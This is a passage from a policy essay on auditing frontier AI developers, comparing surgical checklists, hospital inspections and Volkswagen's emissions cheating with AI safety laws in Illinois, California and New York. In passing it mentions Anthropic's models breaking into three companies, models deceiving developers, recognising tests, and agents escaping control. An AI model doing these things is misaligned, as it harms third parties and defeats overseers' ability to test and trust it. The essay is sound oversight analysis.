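| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one Canadian province |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
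| How the checklist arrived | Local teams introduced it with training and support from researchers | Hospitals introduced it under provincial reporting rules |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | Fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, not statistically significant |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | Fell from 3.86% to 3.82%, not statistically significant |

Both studies compared patients before and after the change, and neither had a control group. The eight hospitals might have been improving anyway, or their staff might have taken more care because researchers were watching. The Ontario study included many more patients, so chance is a less likely explanation for its result. But its hospitals started with fewer deaths to prevent, and the study covered only three months before the change and three months after.

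The Ontario result also does not rule out a substantial benefit. Its margin of error ran from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a rise of 3%. That excludes anything like the near-halving of deaths in the earlier study, but a 20% fall would have meant about 150 fewer deaths in three months.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety, argued in a commentary that the Ontario checklist had probably failed because staff were not really using it. Hospitals had reported using it in almost every operation, but such reports can be unreliable. In a 2012 study at a children's hospital in Texas, staff had completed the pre-operation checklist in every case, according to the records. Observers watched 142 of those operations and never saw a team complete the whole list. On average, teams carried out 4 of the 13 items.

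Defenders of a checklist that fails can always claim that nobody used it properly, so a randomised trial is a better test. In Norway, researchers randomised the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals adopted a checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, according to their 2015 paper. Deaths also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount across both hospitals. The most plausible reading of the evidence is that a good surgical checklist prevents harm when staff use it, and that a government can much more easily require hospitals to have a checklist than get staff to use it.

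The surgical checklist also differed from most AI checklists in that doctors already knew its main items prevented harm. Giving antibiotics before an operation, for example, reduces infections even if the surgeon doubts that checklists help. AI developers have a few items like this, such as checking that a test environment can't reach the internet. That check might have caught the contractor's mistake that let Anthropic's models break into three companies. But nobody has a proven list for preventing a capable model from deceiving its developer.

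### Getting reviewers to look for danger

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warned that legal mandates invite minimum effort, told Jefferson Public Radio that mandates can also make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Ontario's experience fits his warning. But purely voluntary reviews miss the companies that refuse them, so it makes sense to choose legal requirements that are still useful when a company does the minimum. For example, a reluctant company can meet a requirement for an attack-testing policy just by writing one, but it would learn something about its safeguards if the law required outside experts to spend 200 hours attacking them.

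#### Judging whether safeguards are adequate

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. NYU Stern similarly wants states to set standards for what counts as an adequate framework. Judging adequacy would stop Company B from passing with an empty promise, but nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. The Nimrod case also shows that an adequacy document can have as little substance as a compliance audit.

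As a smaller first step, Illinois could revive the idea California dropped and have auditors report which of the companies' promises are too vague to check. This requires careful reading rather than a new science of AI safety, and it would remove the advantage companies now get from being vague.

#### Arriving unannounced

Surprise visits make it harder for a company to tidy up beforehand, but staff can still change their behavior once the reviewers arrive. Accreditors inspect American hospitals unannounced and usually stay for several days. Barnett, Olenski and Jena reported in 2017 that, across 1,984 hospitals, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of patients admitted in the weeks before and after. Staff apparently took more care while the inspectors were there, so the inspectors saw better care than the hospitals usually gave.

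To see how a company behaves when it isn't being inspected, an AI auditor could pick 20 dates at random from the past year and ask for logs showing what the company's agents did on those days, which alarms went off and how staff responded. The company can't change how it behaved on those days, but someone would have to make sure that it couldn't alter the logs.

#### Letting reviewers choose the methods

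A company that knows a test in advance can cheat on it, as Volkswagen did. It installed software in about 482,000 American diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and fully activated the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them around, a method the company hadn't prepared for.

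Testing is harder with AI, because a model may recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to. Reviewers should therefore be free to design some of their own tests and keep them secret, although this makes results from different companies harder to compare. The best approach would combine a public set of tests for every developer's models with a secret set that changes each year.

#### Learning from incidents

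Incidents show how well safeguards work outside a test, but the new laws require developers to report surprisingly few of them. Illinois requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques to undermine its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a developer's AI agents broke into another company without hurting anyone, the developer could dispute whether it had to report the break-in.

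The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered such a case more clearly. It counted any incident in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. California's bill also had broader definitions until the September amendments narrowed some of them to incidents that caused harm.

Near misses are especially useful for testing audits because they are much more common than catastrophes. If a developer gets a clean audit in March and loses control of its agents in May, officials can ask what the auditor checked. Outsiders won't be able to compare a developer's audits with its incidents in Illinois, which will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2029. A developer that reports many incidents may be better at noticing them, so officials should penalize developers for hiding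 incidents, not for reporting many.

#### Publishing the reasoning

An Illinois auditor's report must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. The law doesn't require the company to explain why it chose its thresholds or why it expects its safeguards to work. Without that explanation, an outside expert can confirm that the company did what it promised but can't judge whether the promised measures were worthwhile.

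Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argues that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work, Jefferson Public Radio reported. She expects this to encourage more thorough reviews. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests.

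Some details of safeguards have to stay secret, but much of the reasoning is harmless to publish. METR was able to criticise Anthropic's survey because it knew how the company had run it, and those details would not help anyone build a weapon.
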